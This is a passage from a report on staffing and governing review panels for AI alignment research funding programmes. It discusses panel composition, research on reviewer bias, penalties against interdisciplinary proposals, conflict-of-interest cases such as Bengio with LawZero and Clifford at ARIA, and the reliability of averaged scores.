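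By July 2025, the UK government's list had 31 named members and two vacancies. Their job titles suggest the following breakdown:

| Main post | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Government, public agency or international organisation | 19 |
| University or research institute | 6 |
| Company | 2 |
| Other, such as a policy council or an innovation centre | 4 |

One of the 19 is uncertain, because South Korea's nominee is listed with the same job title as Nigeria's, probably through a copying error. Some of the officials are also scientists, including Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser, but others are not. The United States, for example, nominated a lawyer from its Commerce Department.

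This mix suits the report, though it would be wrong for a panel that checks machine learning experiments. The members comment on drafts and then promote the findings in their own countries, and an official is often better than a professor at spotting a paragraph that ministers will misread. Nomination leaves gaps in expertise to chance, since each country chooses one person without knowing whom the others will send. Late nominations can help a little. Australia had not named anyone by July 2025, but its representative for the 2026 edition was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

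Members from so many backgrounds will not always agree. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) allow the report to record dissenting views when efforts to reach a consensus fail. A panel that mixes officials and scientists needs a rule like this, or the officials may take the scientists' silence for agreement.

The United Nations recruited its scientific panel on AI through an open call. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. With about 65 applicants for each seat, the selectors can fill gaps in expertise as well as in regional representation. But reading 2,600 applications is a lot of work, which a small alignment programme could reduce by limiting the call to one or two seats.

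CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Its advisory council combines institutional seats with places open to applicants. In late 2024, CIFAR invited people from any discipline or sector to apply for three places with a CV and a statement of up to 250 words. Members meet monthly by video and receive a small annual payment.

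*CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists two co-directors and nine other members. Six of the 11 are professors: four in computing, one in law and one in philosophy and media studies. The other five hold senior posts at CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes. The co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, are a computer security researcher and a law professor, so the leadership has some background for proposals about regulating AI. Sheila McIlraith is the only member whose published biography mentions alignment. This may be enough for a programme that covers AI safety broadly, but if many alignment proposals came in, she would have little expert help in reviewing them.

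Monthly meetings probably help a council like this one. A lawyer and a machine learning researcher who meet twice a year may spend most of their meetings working out what each means by "robust" or "liable".

The Canadian government has also separated researchers from business leaders. According to The Logic, it asked researchers, including Bengio, to advise on the risks of AI, while executives from companies such as Cohere, an AI developer, and Canadian Tire, a retailer, would advise on its adoption. This lets each group go into detail, but neither has to persuade the other. If one group gives a minister a warning and the other an enthusiastic plan, the minister has to weigh them alone.

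LawZero has a governing board rather than a scientific panel. LawZero (2026) appointed six directors in January of that year:

- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute;
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari;
- Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal;
- John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce;
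- Bengio himself.

The board's priorities for its first year include fundraising and a strategy for obtaining computing power, and its members have plenty of relevant experience. But Bengio, the only AI researcher among them, is also LawZero's scientific director. If LawZero's main research idea stopped working, the other five would depend on him to tell them. LawZero's team page also lists scientists whose main posts are elsewhere, including the heads of METR and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. The board could ask one of these scientists for a second opinion each year.

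LawZero also has an advisory council, whose first two members were the former prime ministers Stefan Löfven of Sweden and Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand. They are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026). Former heads of government can reach officials whom scientists cannot, which is useful to an organisation seeking money and computers from governments.

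The recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, the non-profit adviser Bridgespan Group and the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais helped LawZero search for directors and design its governance. Search firms can find capable people the founders have never met, but they are less likely to know which of two little-known learning theorists is the better reviewer. A programme hiring for a scientific panel should therefore ask scientists to suggest names as well.

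### How close a reviewer should be to the work

A reviewer who works on the same problem as the applicant knows the most about it but may also have the strongest feelings about it. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from medical research and may not carry over fully to alignment.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that reviewed them at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

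Comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would be misleading, because good scientists get cited more. Li got around this by using the difference between each committee's permanent members, who serve for four years, and its temporary members, who have similar scientific records but less influence. Suppose two applicants at the same meeting have each been cited by three committee members. If two of the three are permanent for one applicant and only one is permanent for the other, the first applicant has the more influential supporters without necessarily being the better scientist.

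Li found a bias toward familiar work. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have. One NIH reviewer expressed this attitude in a guide for applicants: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

But close reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. To measure the quality of unfunded applications, Li matched their titles to articles that the same scientists published soon afterwards and counted the citations. This was possible because NIH applicants often submit nearly finished research. In the 2013 draft, Li estimated that ignoring close ties would lower the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%.

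The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the published estimate as around 3%. In the final version of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li wrote that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

Li's draft includes a simple model of why a committee might listen to a reviewer it knows to be biased. The committee wants to fund an application only if its expected quality is above U, the value of the best other use of the money. An unbiased reviewer recommends applications above that threshold, while a reviewer who gets a private benefit B from seeing the field funded recommends those above U − B.

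On a scale of 0 to 100, let U be 70 and B be 5. The biased reviewer recommends every application that looks better than 65. The committee will sometimes fund an application worth 67 by mistake, but the average recommended application is worth more than 70, so the committee benefits from following the advice. If B were 40, the reviewer would recommend almost everything. The committee would learn nothing from the recommendations and, in Li's model, would fund nothing in that reviewer's field.

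A programme might accept a loss as small as 2% to 3% in return for a panel that applicants trust. But an NIH committee has a theme, such as cell signalling, so even its more distant members are biologists. A small alignment panel that excludes its only learning theorist may have to give the proposal to a psychologist, and the loss could then be much larger than Li's estimate.

Reviewers who work close to a proposal's topic can also be harsher than those who work further from it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real competition at a US medical school for research ideas on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 scientists, including some who had published on these diseases and some who had no connection with them. Each scientist scored 15 of the 150 proposals, chosen at random, from 1 to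 10, without knowing who had written them or what anyone else thought.

The researchers measured the distance between a scientist and a proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords for the scientist's work with those for the proposal. Scientists gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest scientists scored proposals about 1.1 points lower than the farthest did, which is a large difference when typical scores differ by only a few points. If only the closest experts had done the scoring, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking of 150.

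Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more problems. For example, an outsider may find a plan to block a hormone exciting, but someone who has worked with the hormone will remember that it breaks down in the blood within minutes.

Li found that reviewers favoured work close to their own, while Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers judged such work more harshly. Differences between the two settings could explain this. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and argued for proposals in a meeting, where loyalty to a field can affect the outcome. The medical school's reviewers worked alone on anonymous proposals. Li also measured closeness by whether the reviewer had cited the applicant, while Boudreau and colleagues used the subject of the proposal. An alignment programme that names its applicants and holds panel meetings looks more like the NIH, and one that collects anonymous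 written scores looks more like the medical school.

In either setting, a proposal's score depends partly on who reads it. A learning theory proposal read by two learning theorists may be judged more strictly than an equally good economics proposal read by two computer scientists. The chair can reduce this unfairness by choosing readers whose expertise is about equally close to the topic of each proposal. Adding more outsiders is a poor substitute, because Boudreau and colleagues found signs that experts' rankings were more meaningful than the average ranking of a larger, less expert group, particularly among the best proposals.

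Boudreau and colleagues found that expert readers gave higher scores to proposals with a little novelty but lower scores to the most novel ones. They measured novelty by counting pairs of keywords in a proposal that had never appeared together in earlier research. They could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. Even so, a programme that wants unusual ideas should be careful about relying on average scores. It could let each reader champion one proposal, much as ARPA-E's directors tended to favour projects with a champion.

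### Proposals that cross fields

Many alignment proposals combine disciplines, and interdisciplinary proposals do worse in ordinary funding competitions. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) found this in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, which analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014.

Applicants had to choose subject codes from a list of 1,238 and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues converted these percentages into a score from 0, for a project in one field, to 1, for an even split between very different fields. A project by a biologist and an artist scores higher than one by a biochemist and a geneticist. They borrowed the method from ecology, where it measures how varied the species in a habitat are.

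The more a proposal crossed fields, the lower its chance of success. Their fitted equation for the probability of funding is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × d)),

where d is the score. This gives about 20.5% for a proposal with a score of 0 and 14.7% for one with a score of 1. In other words, the most interdisciplinary proposals had a little under three-quarters of the chance of the least. The pattern held in nearly all research fields, and differences between universities did not explain it.

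*Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* reports a similar pattern at the European Research Council, where interdisciplinary applications succeeded less often than others in each of the first four years of two grant schemes.

None of this proves that reviewers were unfair. Interdisciplinary proposals may be less focused, or teams may underestimate how long it takes to learn each other's methods. Bromham and colleagues considered these possibilities alongside the common complaint that no reviewer understands the whole proposal. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, but they suggested finding reviewers who have worked across several fields.

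Gabriele Bammer, an Australian researcher who studies interdisciplinary work, gave a reason such reviewers might help. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer argued that specialists may be unable to judge how a team plans to combine its disciplines.

Bammer's letter *Funding* gives the example of a study on whether doctors could treat heroin users with pharmaceutical heroin. The team also needed to know whether this apparent permissiveness would affect illegal drug use or attract users to the area. A specialist in drug treatment could easily have considered that question a distraction.

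Alignment has similar questions. A team might use economic theory to design a reward that makes honesty an AI model's best strategy. An economist would check that the reward does this, and a machine learning researcher would check that the training runs properly. Someone who has worked in both fields is more likely to ask whether a trained model chooses its best strategy, as the theory assumes.

### The smallest panel for three fields

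The minimum size of a panel can be calculated for a hypothetical programme with 30 full proposals. Ten are in learning theory (the mathematics of what a system can learn from data), six in economics and five in cognitive science. The other nine combine two fields: four learning theory and economics, three learning theory and cognitive science, and two economics and cognitive science.

Each proposal needs two competent readers, meaning people who have done research in its field. If a proposal spans two fields, each reader must have done research in at least one of them, and at least one reader must have worked in both, to address Bammer's concern.

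A panel with two readers for each of three fields has six places to fill. A person who has worked in two of the fields can fill two places, so three people are enough if each covers a different pair: learning theory and economics, learning theory and cognitive science, or economics and cognitive science. A panel of two would work only if both members knew all three fields, and such people are very rare.

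The 30 proposals require 60 readings, or 20 per member. This panel meets every requirement until a member has to withdraw. If the member who knows learning theory and economics used to work with an applicant in learning theory, only one competent reader remains for that applicant's proposal.

The panel needs two people with each pair of fields, or six in total, so that every pair is still covered if any one member withdraws. Six specialists, two in each field, would take the same amount of time but do the job less well. Each mixed proposal could have one reader from each side, but nobody could judge how the two sides fit together.

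| Panel | Average readings each | Mixed proposals with a reader who knows both fields | Still works after one withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three people with two fields each | 20 | 9 of 9 | No |
| Six specialists | 10 | 0 of 9 | No |
| Six people with two fields each | 10 | 9 of 9 | Yes |

In a larger programme, reading time becomes the main limit. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals, so assigning two readers to each would mean 202 readings. At 15 readings per person, the load in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, that would take 14 people. The proposals in that experiment averaged only about six pages, so longer ones might need 20 people or more. The chair could use the extra seats to cover smaller fields, such as information theory, instead of adding people from the largest one.

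Job titles are a poor guide to competence. Before making appointments, a chair can send each candidate ten short summaries of typical proposals and ask which they could check in detail, which they could only follow, and which they would have to take on trust. This takes the candidate about half an hour. If fewer than two candidates could check the economics proposals, the chair knows to look for that expertise next.

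None of these readers has to be an official or a consultant. One official could probably read one-page summaries of all 30 proposals in a day and mark those that a government could use. A security auditor needs to see only the few proposals that involve dangerous capabilities or access to sensitive models, and the programme can pay the auditor by the day.

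## Handling conflicts of interest

Most senior people in AI have several conflicts of interest, and having one is not misconduct. In March 2026, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* that Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, would chair the panel assessing applications for a new £40 million AI research lab. Hadsell has worked for the company since 2014.

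A programme therefore has to decide which ties to accept and what to ask of the people who have them. Both decisions depend on how much power the member has and whether the programme learns of the tie before or after appointing them.

### Yoshua Bengio, the Alignment Project and LawZero

Bengio joined the Alignment Project's advisory board in July 2025. In February 2026 the project announced a grant for work he leads at his non-profit, LawZero. In the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute listed LawZero first among its three examples of funded work and named Bengio as LawZero's founder, but did not mention that he advised the fund. The government had previously made his advisory role public.

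The government disclosed the size of the grant in October 2026, in its answer to the House of Lords. Kahl reports that LawZero was to receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads. The money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. The grant is about one and a half times the project's average and 2.6% of the project's £27 million.

The Canadian and German governments have since backed LawZero with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The British grant is well under 1% of that, but a grant from AISI is also an endorsement, and LawZero had it before the larger sum arrived.

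The government's answer left out declarations and recusals, but Kahl alleges no wrongdoing by Bengio, and none of these facts implies any.

The minister's assurance that the board has no role in choosing grants covers only influence over awards. An adviser can also influence priorities, which is harder to see. Suppose an adviser's non-profit builds systems in which one AI model checks another, and the draft research agenda gives this approach a single line. The adviser sincerely argues that it deserves two pages. Months later, reviewers score every proposal for its relevance to the agenda, and the non-profit's proposal scores higher than it would have under the original draft, even though the adviser has never seen an application.

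Nobody outside AISI can tell whether anything like this happened. An agenda may also match an adviser's work innocently, because AISI's staff had admired the approach for years and invited the adviser for that reason.

In its published rule on conflicts of interest, the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts from the first stage of review onwards. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the priorities were already public by then. Kahl notes that the government's guidance on grant competitions warns against tailoring a scheme to a particular applicant, but it is unclear whether this guidance applies to the advisory board.

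A programme can keep the draft agenda from before its advisers commented, their comments, and the final version. If anyone later asks whether an adviser shaped a call that funded the adviser's own organisation, an auditor can compare the drafts in an afternoon. Barring advisers from commenting on their own approach would be a poor solution, since programmes recruit them largely for their views on which approaches are promising.

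Even when the board has no part in selection, staff may defer to its members. AISI's staff made the first cut, and they may have found it awkward to reject a proposal from Bengio, a Turing Award winner who was advising them. His recusal would not have prevented this. The programme could have prevented it, and perhaps did, by sending any application from an adviser's organisation to two reviewers who don't work for AISI and have no dealings with the board.

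Bengio has other ties to the same network. According to Kahl, Bengio chairs the group advising the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a backer of the Alignment Project. In April 2025, the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. He needed researchers and writers for the International AI Safety Report, and Mila could employ them. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest in the contract, as the law requires. When a member of the Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that officials had carried one out.

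Kahl's main complaint is that each of these checks covers only one decision. An official examining the Mila contract has no reason to think about the Alignment Project's agenda. The simplest fix is to ask each expert for a full list of current roles and have one person in the programme compare it with everything the programme asks that expert to do.

A government can say that it asked for declarations without revealing their contents. In November 2026, an MP asked whether any lobbyists on the UK Soft Power Council, which advises the Foreign Office, worked for foreign governments. The minister replied that all members had to declare any conflicts before their appointment, according to UK Parliament's *UK Soft Power Council* (2026). This confirms that a procedure existed, which is more than the Lords learned about the Alignment Project. But the minister didn't say whether any of the lobbyists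 worked for foreign governments, or what officials had done with the declarations.

### ARIA's chair takes a job at Anthropic

In September 2026 Matt Clifford, ARIA's founding chair, became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs and intended to do both jobs. His role at Anthropic covered the company's dealings with governments outside North America.

Officials had known about the plan since 31 July. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later wrote to Parliament that they had assessed whether Clifford could continue as chair and agreed conditions in August with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards to stop him using information from ARIA to the company's advantage.

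Anthropic's new hire became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA invests public money in research that often involves AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, and what would prevent any transfer of commercially valuable information to Anthropic, "intentional or otherwise". She also asked whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to manage.

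Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, notes that the Guardian described Clifford as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while he presented the decision as his own. Onwurah was not satisfied and said "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

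He did not leave at once. McDonald agreed that he would stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, under stricter conditions:

- Clifford would withdraw from any discussion or decision that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, directly or indirectly, including funding decisions that could influence the wider AI sector.
- He would not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA would take care over what sensitive information it shared.
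- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the two months.
- He would not use his position as chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He would consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA, and report any concerns early.

ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these conditions, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

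The August conditions would have been reasonable for an ordinary panel member who had to withdraw from a few proposals, but a chair also has influence outside particular decisions. The chair helps set the agenda, talks regularly to the chief executive and hears about plans long before they become proposals. At ARIA the chief executive approves the programme directors' choices, as with the cancelled £18 million grant, so someone who oversees the chief executive can influence a project without ever discussing it.

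Several of the conditions also depend on Clifford's own judgement. Suppose ARIA wanted to fund a free tool for finding errors in software that AI models write. Every AI company would gain, and Anthropic might gain more than most because so many programmers use its models. McDonald's letter doesn't name anyone to decide whether that benefit would be disproportionate. The board's secretary or another senior member could have made that decision with Clifford out of the room.

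The ban on partnerships is much clearer, but it meant that a whole agency could not make agreements with a leading AI company for two months because of one person's job. If a team at ARIA had needed special access to one of Anthropic's models, it would have had to wait. The ban also covered only new agreements, and ARIA and Anthropic both already backed the Alignment Project.

McDonald did not give Onwurah a test for when recusal is not enough. The letter implies that there must be one, since officials had assessed whether the conflict "could be mitigated sufficiently" for Clifford to stay. Without a written test, officials had to judge the case of a particular, well-connected person who wanted to keep the post. An existing rule would have been easier to apply, for example one that barred anyone from chairing the agency while working for a company in a field it funds. McDonald has since asked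 officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.

### The United Nations' scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research for governments and awards no grants, so its members cannot direct money to themselves. They can still lend the UN's authority to a view that suits an employer. For instance, a member who worked for an AI company might sincerely argue that the panel should call a risk speculative.

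According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them, and agreed measures such as recusal where a candidate's ties called for them. It is right to assess interests first, because selectors can then respond to an awkward tie by choosing somebody else, and the UN had plenty of other applicants. After an appointment, they have to ask a colleague to give something up, and British officials were in roughly that position with Clifford.

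The General Assembly's 2025 resolution creating the panel also allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. This stops a single company or university from filling a large part of the panel, though it doesn't remove any member's conflict of interest. A small alignment programme could copy the rule with a limit of one.

A declaration made before appointment goes out of date. The panel's members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026, and LawZero announced its funding from Canada and Germany some months later. Bengio probably could not have described that funding in full on a form he filled in before his appointment. The UN may well have asked him for an update. To be sure of getting updates, a programme should ask every member for a new declaration each year and a short note within two weeks of any new job, grant or investment.

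### Evidence from drug regulation and medical research

No published study measures how conflicts of interest affect alignment panels. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where panel decisions and members' outside ties are easier to count.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) compared the votes of 1,379 members with the financial interests they had reported. The data cover 15,739 votes at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

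Members whose only ties were to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the company's favour that members with no ties had. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting that way, a member with ties only to that company would have a 60% chance. Members who served on an advisory board for that company and for none of its competitors had almost five times the odds, which would raise the 50% chance to 83%.

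The estimated odds for members with ties to both the company and its competitors were 1.16 times those for members with no ties, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Perhaps people who work with several companies feel less loyal to any one of them.

Pham-Kanter could not show that the ties caused the votes. A company might invite experts to advise it because they already like its drug, in which case the estimate could overstate the effect of a tie. The FDA had also screened the members, so the people with the most serious conflicts may never have voted, and the estimate could understate the effect.

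The bias seldom seems to have changed a committee's overall verdict. In a 2006 paper on FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that removing the members with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug but would not have reversed any majority. One reason is that the committees were large, with an average of about 13 people voting on each question in Pham-Kanter's data.

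An alignment proposal may have only two readers. If one of them favours it because of a conflict of interest, half the score is affected, compared with an eighth when two of 16 readers have conflicts. The same bias could therefore do more damage on a small assessment panel, even if alignment experts are no more biased than drug experts.

The difference between one tie and several probably applies fairly well to AI panels. A declaration form should ask whether a member works with one AI company or with several, because an expert with a seat on one company's board, like Zico Kolter at OpenAI, differs from someone who has had small grants from four. But all the large AI companies might prefer research that improves their products over research that supports strict regulation, and a member with ties to all of them could share that preference. The FDA's members voted on one company's drug at a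 time, so their votes provide little evidence about the effect of such a shared interest.

A second body of medical evidence concerns research funders. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 out of 100 industry-funded ones would.

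The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Industry-funded studies scored about as well as others on most measures, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who has received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also choose an easy comparison, such as a rival drug at too low a dose, and still run the trial well. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies may pay for large trials mostly when they already have reason to expect success.

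This result applies most directly when an AI company pays researchers to test its own model. Like a drug maker, the company has a product to sell, and it may control what the researchers can see. A panel judging such a test should read the results before the conclusions, and ask who chose the comparison. The result applies less to OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, because AISI stands between OpenAI and the researchers, and much of the funded work is mathematics or economics with no product attached. Even there, a company could benefit if researchers avoided topics that might annoy a future funder. Lundh's review can't show how common that is, because it compares only studies that researchers carried out.

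### When the EPA barred its own grantees

In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists with current EPA grants from its advisory committees. Pruitt argued that members could not advise the agency independently while taking its money, and said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years. Scientists had to give up either their grant or their committee seat. The ban exempted people who worked for state, local or tribal governments, and it did not apply to scientists employed by the companies that the EPA regulates.

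Pruitt's concern was reasonable, since someone whose laboratory depends on an agency's funding may hesitate to call its science weak. But the EPA already had rules for such cases, which let grantees serve but required them to withdraw from matters involving their own grants. Under the new ban on grantees, a scientist with a grant to study river sediment could not advise the agency on air pollution.

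The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) that after January 2017 the share of members from universities fell by 27 percentage points on the EPA's Science Advisory Board and by 45 points on its Board of Scientific Counselors. The ban can't explain the whole decline, because Pruitt also declined to reappoint many members whose first terms had ended.

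In 2018 the EPA also disbanded a panel of fine-particle specialists that had supported its air quality advisory committee. In April 2019 the committee asked the agency to bring the panel back or appoint one with similar expertise. Disbanding the panel was a separate decision from the ban, but together they left the committee with fewer experts to consult. Federal courts ruled in 2020 that the EPA had not properly justified the ban, and the agency dropped it.

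This episode is probably a better guide to alignment than the medical studies, because it involved the same choice between independence and scarce expertise. Alignment has fewer experts than environmental science, so a similar ban would do more harm. The Alignment Project's first round drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Excluding everybody whose employer had applied would rule out most of the universities where a panel might look for members.

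A programme that bars its grantees but accepts employees of AI companies will tend to replace academics with company scientists, who have conflicts of their own. Any rule should cover public grants, salaries, shares and unpaid work for a friend's organisation, though it can treat these interests differently depending on their size and what the member is deciding.

### Four remedies for one invented member

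The hypothetical programme with 30 full proposals needs six panel members who have each worked in two fields. One of them, Ruth Calder, knows learning theory and economics, and one other member covers the same two fields. Two readers score each proposal from 1 to 10, and the programme can fund ten projects.

Calder is paid £20,000 a year to advise one AI company. She also co-founded a non-profit that has four staff and has submitted a proposal. A former doctoral student of hers leads another proposal, and a third team wants to test the company's latest model for hidden abilities.

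**Disclosure** is the weakest remedy. Calder lists her ties from the past five years on a form, giving the organisation, the kind of tie and a rough value. This takes her about half an hour, and the only drawback for the programme is that publicity may put good candidates off. The programme can reduce that risk by publishing the organisation and the kind of tie but not the value.

Disclosure alone may make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't make enough allowance for it. Advisers may feel freer to push their view once they have given a warning. A panel chair who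 knows a member's work should be better than the volunteers at allowing for bias, but only if the chair acts on the disclosure.

**Recusal** comes next. Calder doesn't read, score or discuss the three proposals, and she leaves the meeting when the panel reaches them. Each then needs a different reader, which adds a few extra readings. If the other member who knows both fields is already reading one of the proposals, the chair has to find an outsider, so the programme should keep a list of people it can pay by the day. Li found at the NIH that informed reviewers can be biased and still be useful, so Calder is worth keeping on the other 27 proposals if her judgement of those is sound.

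Recusal works well for the former student's proposal and the model test, but it has a flaw when Calder's own non-profit is competing for a fixed budget. Suppose the non-profit's proposal averages 7.2 and comes 11th, one place short of a grant. An economics proposal is tenth with an average of 7.5, after Calder gave it an 8 and the other reader gave it a 7. If Calder had also given it a 7, its average would have been 7.0 and the non-profit would have taken the last grant. She could lower a competitor's score in this way without discussing her own proposal, and perhaps without noticing.

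The chair can deal with this by having an outsider rescore every proposal Calder read that finished within one point of the non-profit's, and replacing her scores with the outsider's. That might mean four or five extra readings. If it would mean more, Calder should sit out the whole round, and the programme will have to replace her ten readings.

Under **exclusion from eligibility**, Calder keeps her seat but the non-profit cannot apply. This completely removes the conflict for that organisation, but it penalises the four staff, who had no say in her joining the panel, and the programme may lose a good project. If each of the six members has founded an organisation, all six organisations are excluded.

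A rule barring panel members' organisations from funding has to be narrow. It could cover organisations that a member founded, leads or partly owns, but not universities that only employ them. If the Alignment Project had applied such a rule to its advisers, it would have barred LawZero and Redwood Research but not Carnegie Mellon. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how much those advisers shaped the agenda. They had no role in selecting grants, so the programme would have excluded these organisations to remove an influence that may not have existed.

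**Exclusion from the panel** is the strongest remedy. The programme either doesn't appoint Calder or asks her to leave. Some British bodies put this option in writing. For example, the Ministry of Justice's *MOJ LawtechUK Advisory Board and Ambassadors recruitment* lets the ministry end an appointment to a legal technology advisory board early if the member develops a conflict that the ministry cannot manage. Having the clause in the terms makes it easier to ask a member to leave, because everyone agreed to it before it applied to anyone in particular.

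Without Calder, only one member would know both learning theory and economics, and the panel would fail to meet its own standard if that person also had to withdraw. Her ties to three of the 30 proposals are not enough reason to leave her off the panel. If she had ties to ten, she would be out of the room for much of the meeting, and the programme would do better to find somebody else.

The same ties call for different remedies in different seats. A rough guide for Calder might be:

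| Her seat | Her non-profit applies | Her former student applies | She takes a full-time job at the AI company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory board | Disclose, keep a record of her comments on priorities, and send the proposal to outside reviewers | Disclose | Disclose, and withdraw from items about the company |
| Assessment panel | Rescore close rivals, or she sits out the round | Withdraw from that proposal | Withdraw from proposals that affect the company, or leave if there are many |
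| Selection board | Sit out the round | Withdraw from that proposal | Leave, if the company could gain from the awards |
| Chair of the programme | The non-profit cannot apply | Withdraw, with a deputy in charge | Leave |

The table sets stricter rules for the selection board because board members compare every proposal with every other, so withdrawing from one item achieves little. It sets the strictest rules for the chair, for the reasons that made Clifford's position difficult. Someone other than the member concerned should decide which row and column apply and record the decision in a sentence or two.

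Timing matters most for the last column. Calder should tell the programme when serious talks about the job begin, which may be months before she signs anything. From that day she would receive no papers that could help the company, and a deputy could start preparing to take over. If the talks fail, she can resume her work, and the programme will have lost a few weeks of her time.

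## Scoring and selecting projects

In the invented programme, Ruth Calder's non-profit missed the last grant by 0.3 points. Even if nobody had a conflict of interest, the programme could not be confident that it had funded the better project, because each proposal's average score came from two people, and two others might well have ranked the proposals in the opposite order.

### The reliability of an average score

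Inter-rater reliability is how far reviewers agree about the same proposals, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (fully). A simple model shows what affects it. Suppose every proposal has a true quality, and a reviewer's score is that quality plus an error of the reviewer's own, which might come from a hurried reading or a dislike of the method. If quality has variance Q across the proposals and the errors have variance E, the reliability of one reviewer's score is

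r = Q / (Q + E).

This is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers who score the same proposals. Averaging the scores of k reviewers leaves Q unchanged but divides E by k, as long as the reviewers' errors are independent. The reliability of the average is then Q / (Q + E/k), which simplifies to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, published in 1910. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.2, the combined reliability of three reviewers is 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. The last column of the table shows how many readings the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals would need.

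| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of the average | Readings for 101 proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 202 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 303 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1,010 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1,616 |

If each reviewer did 15 readings, 1,616 readings would require 108 reviewers. Few alignment programmes could find that many competent reviewers who had not applied for the funding themselves.

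A reliability of 0.2 is low but not unusual. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

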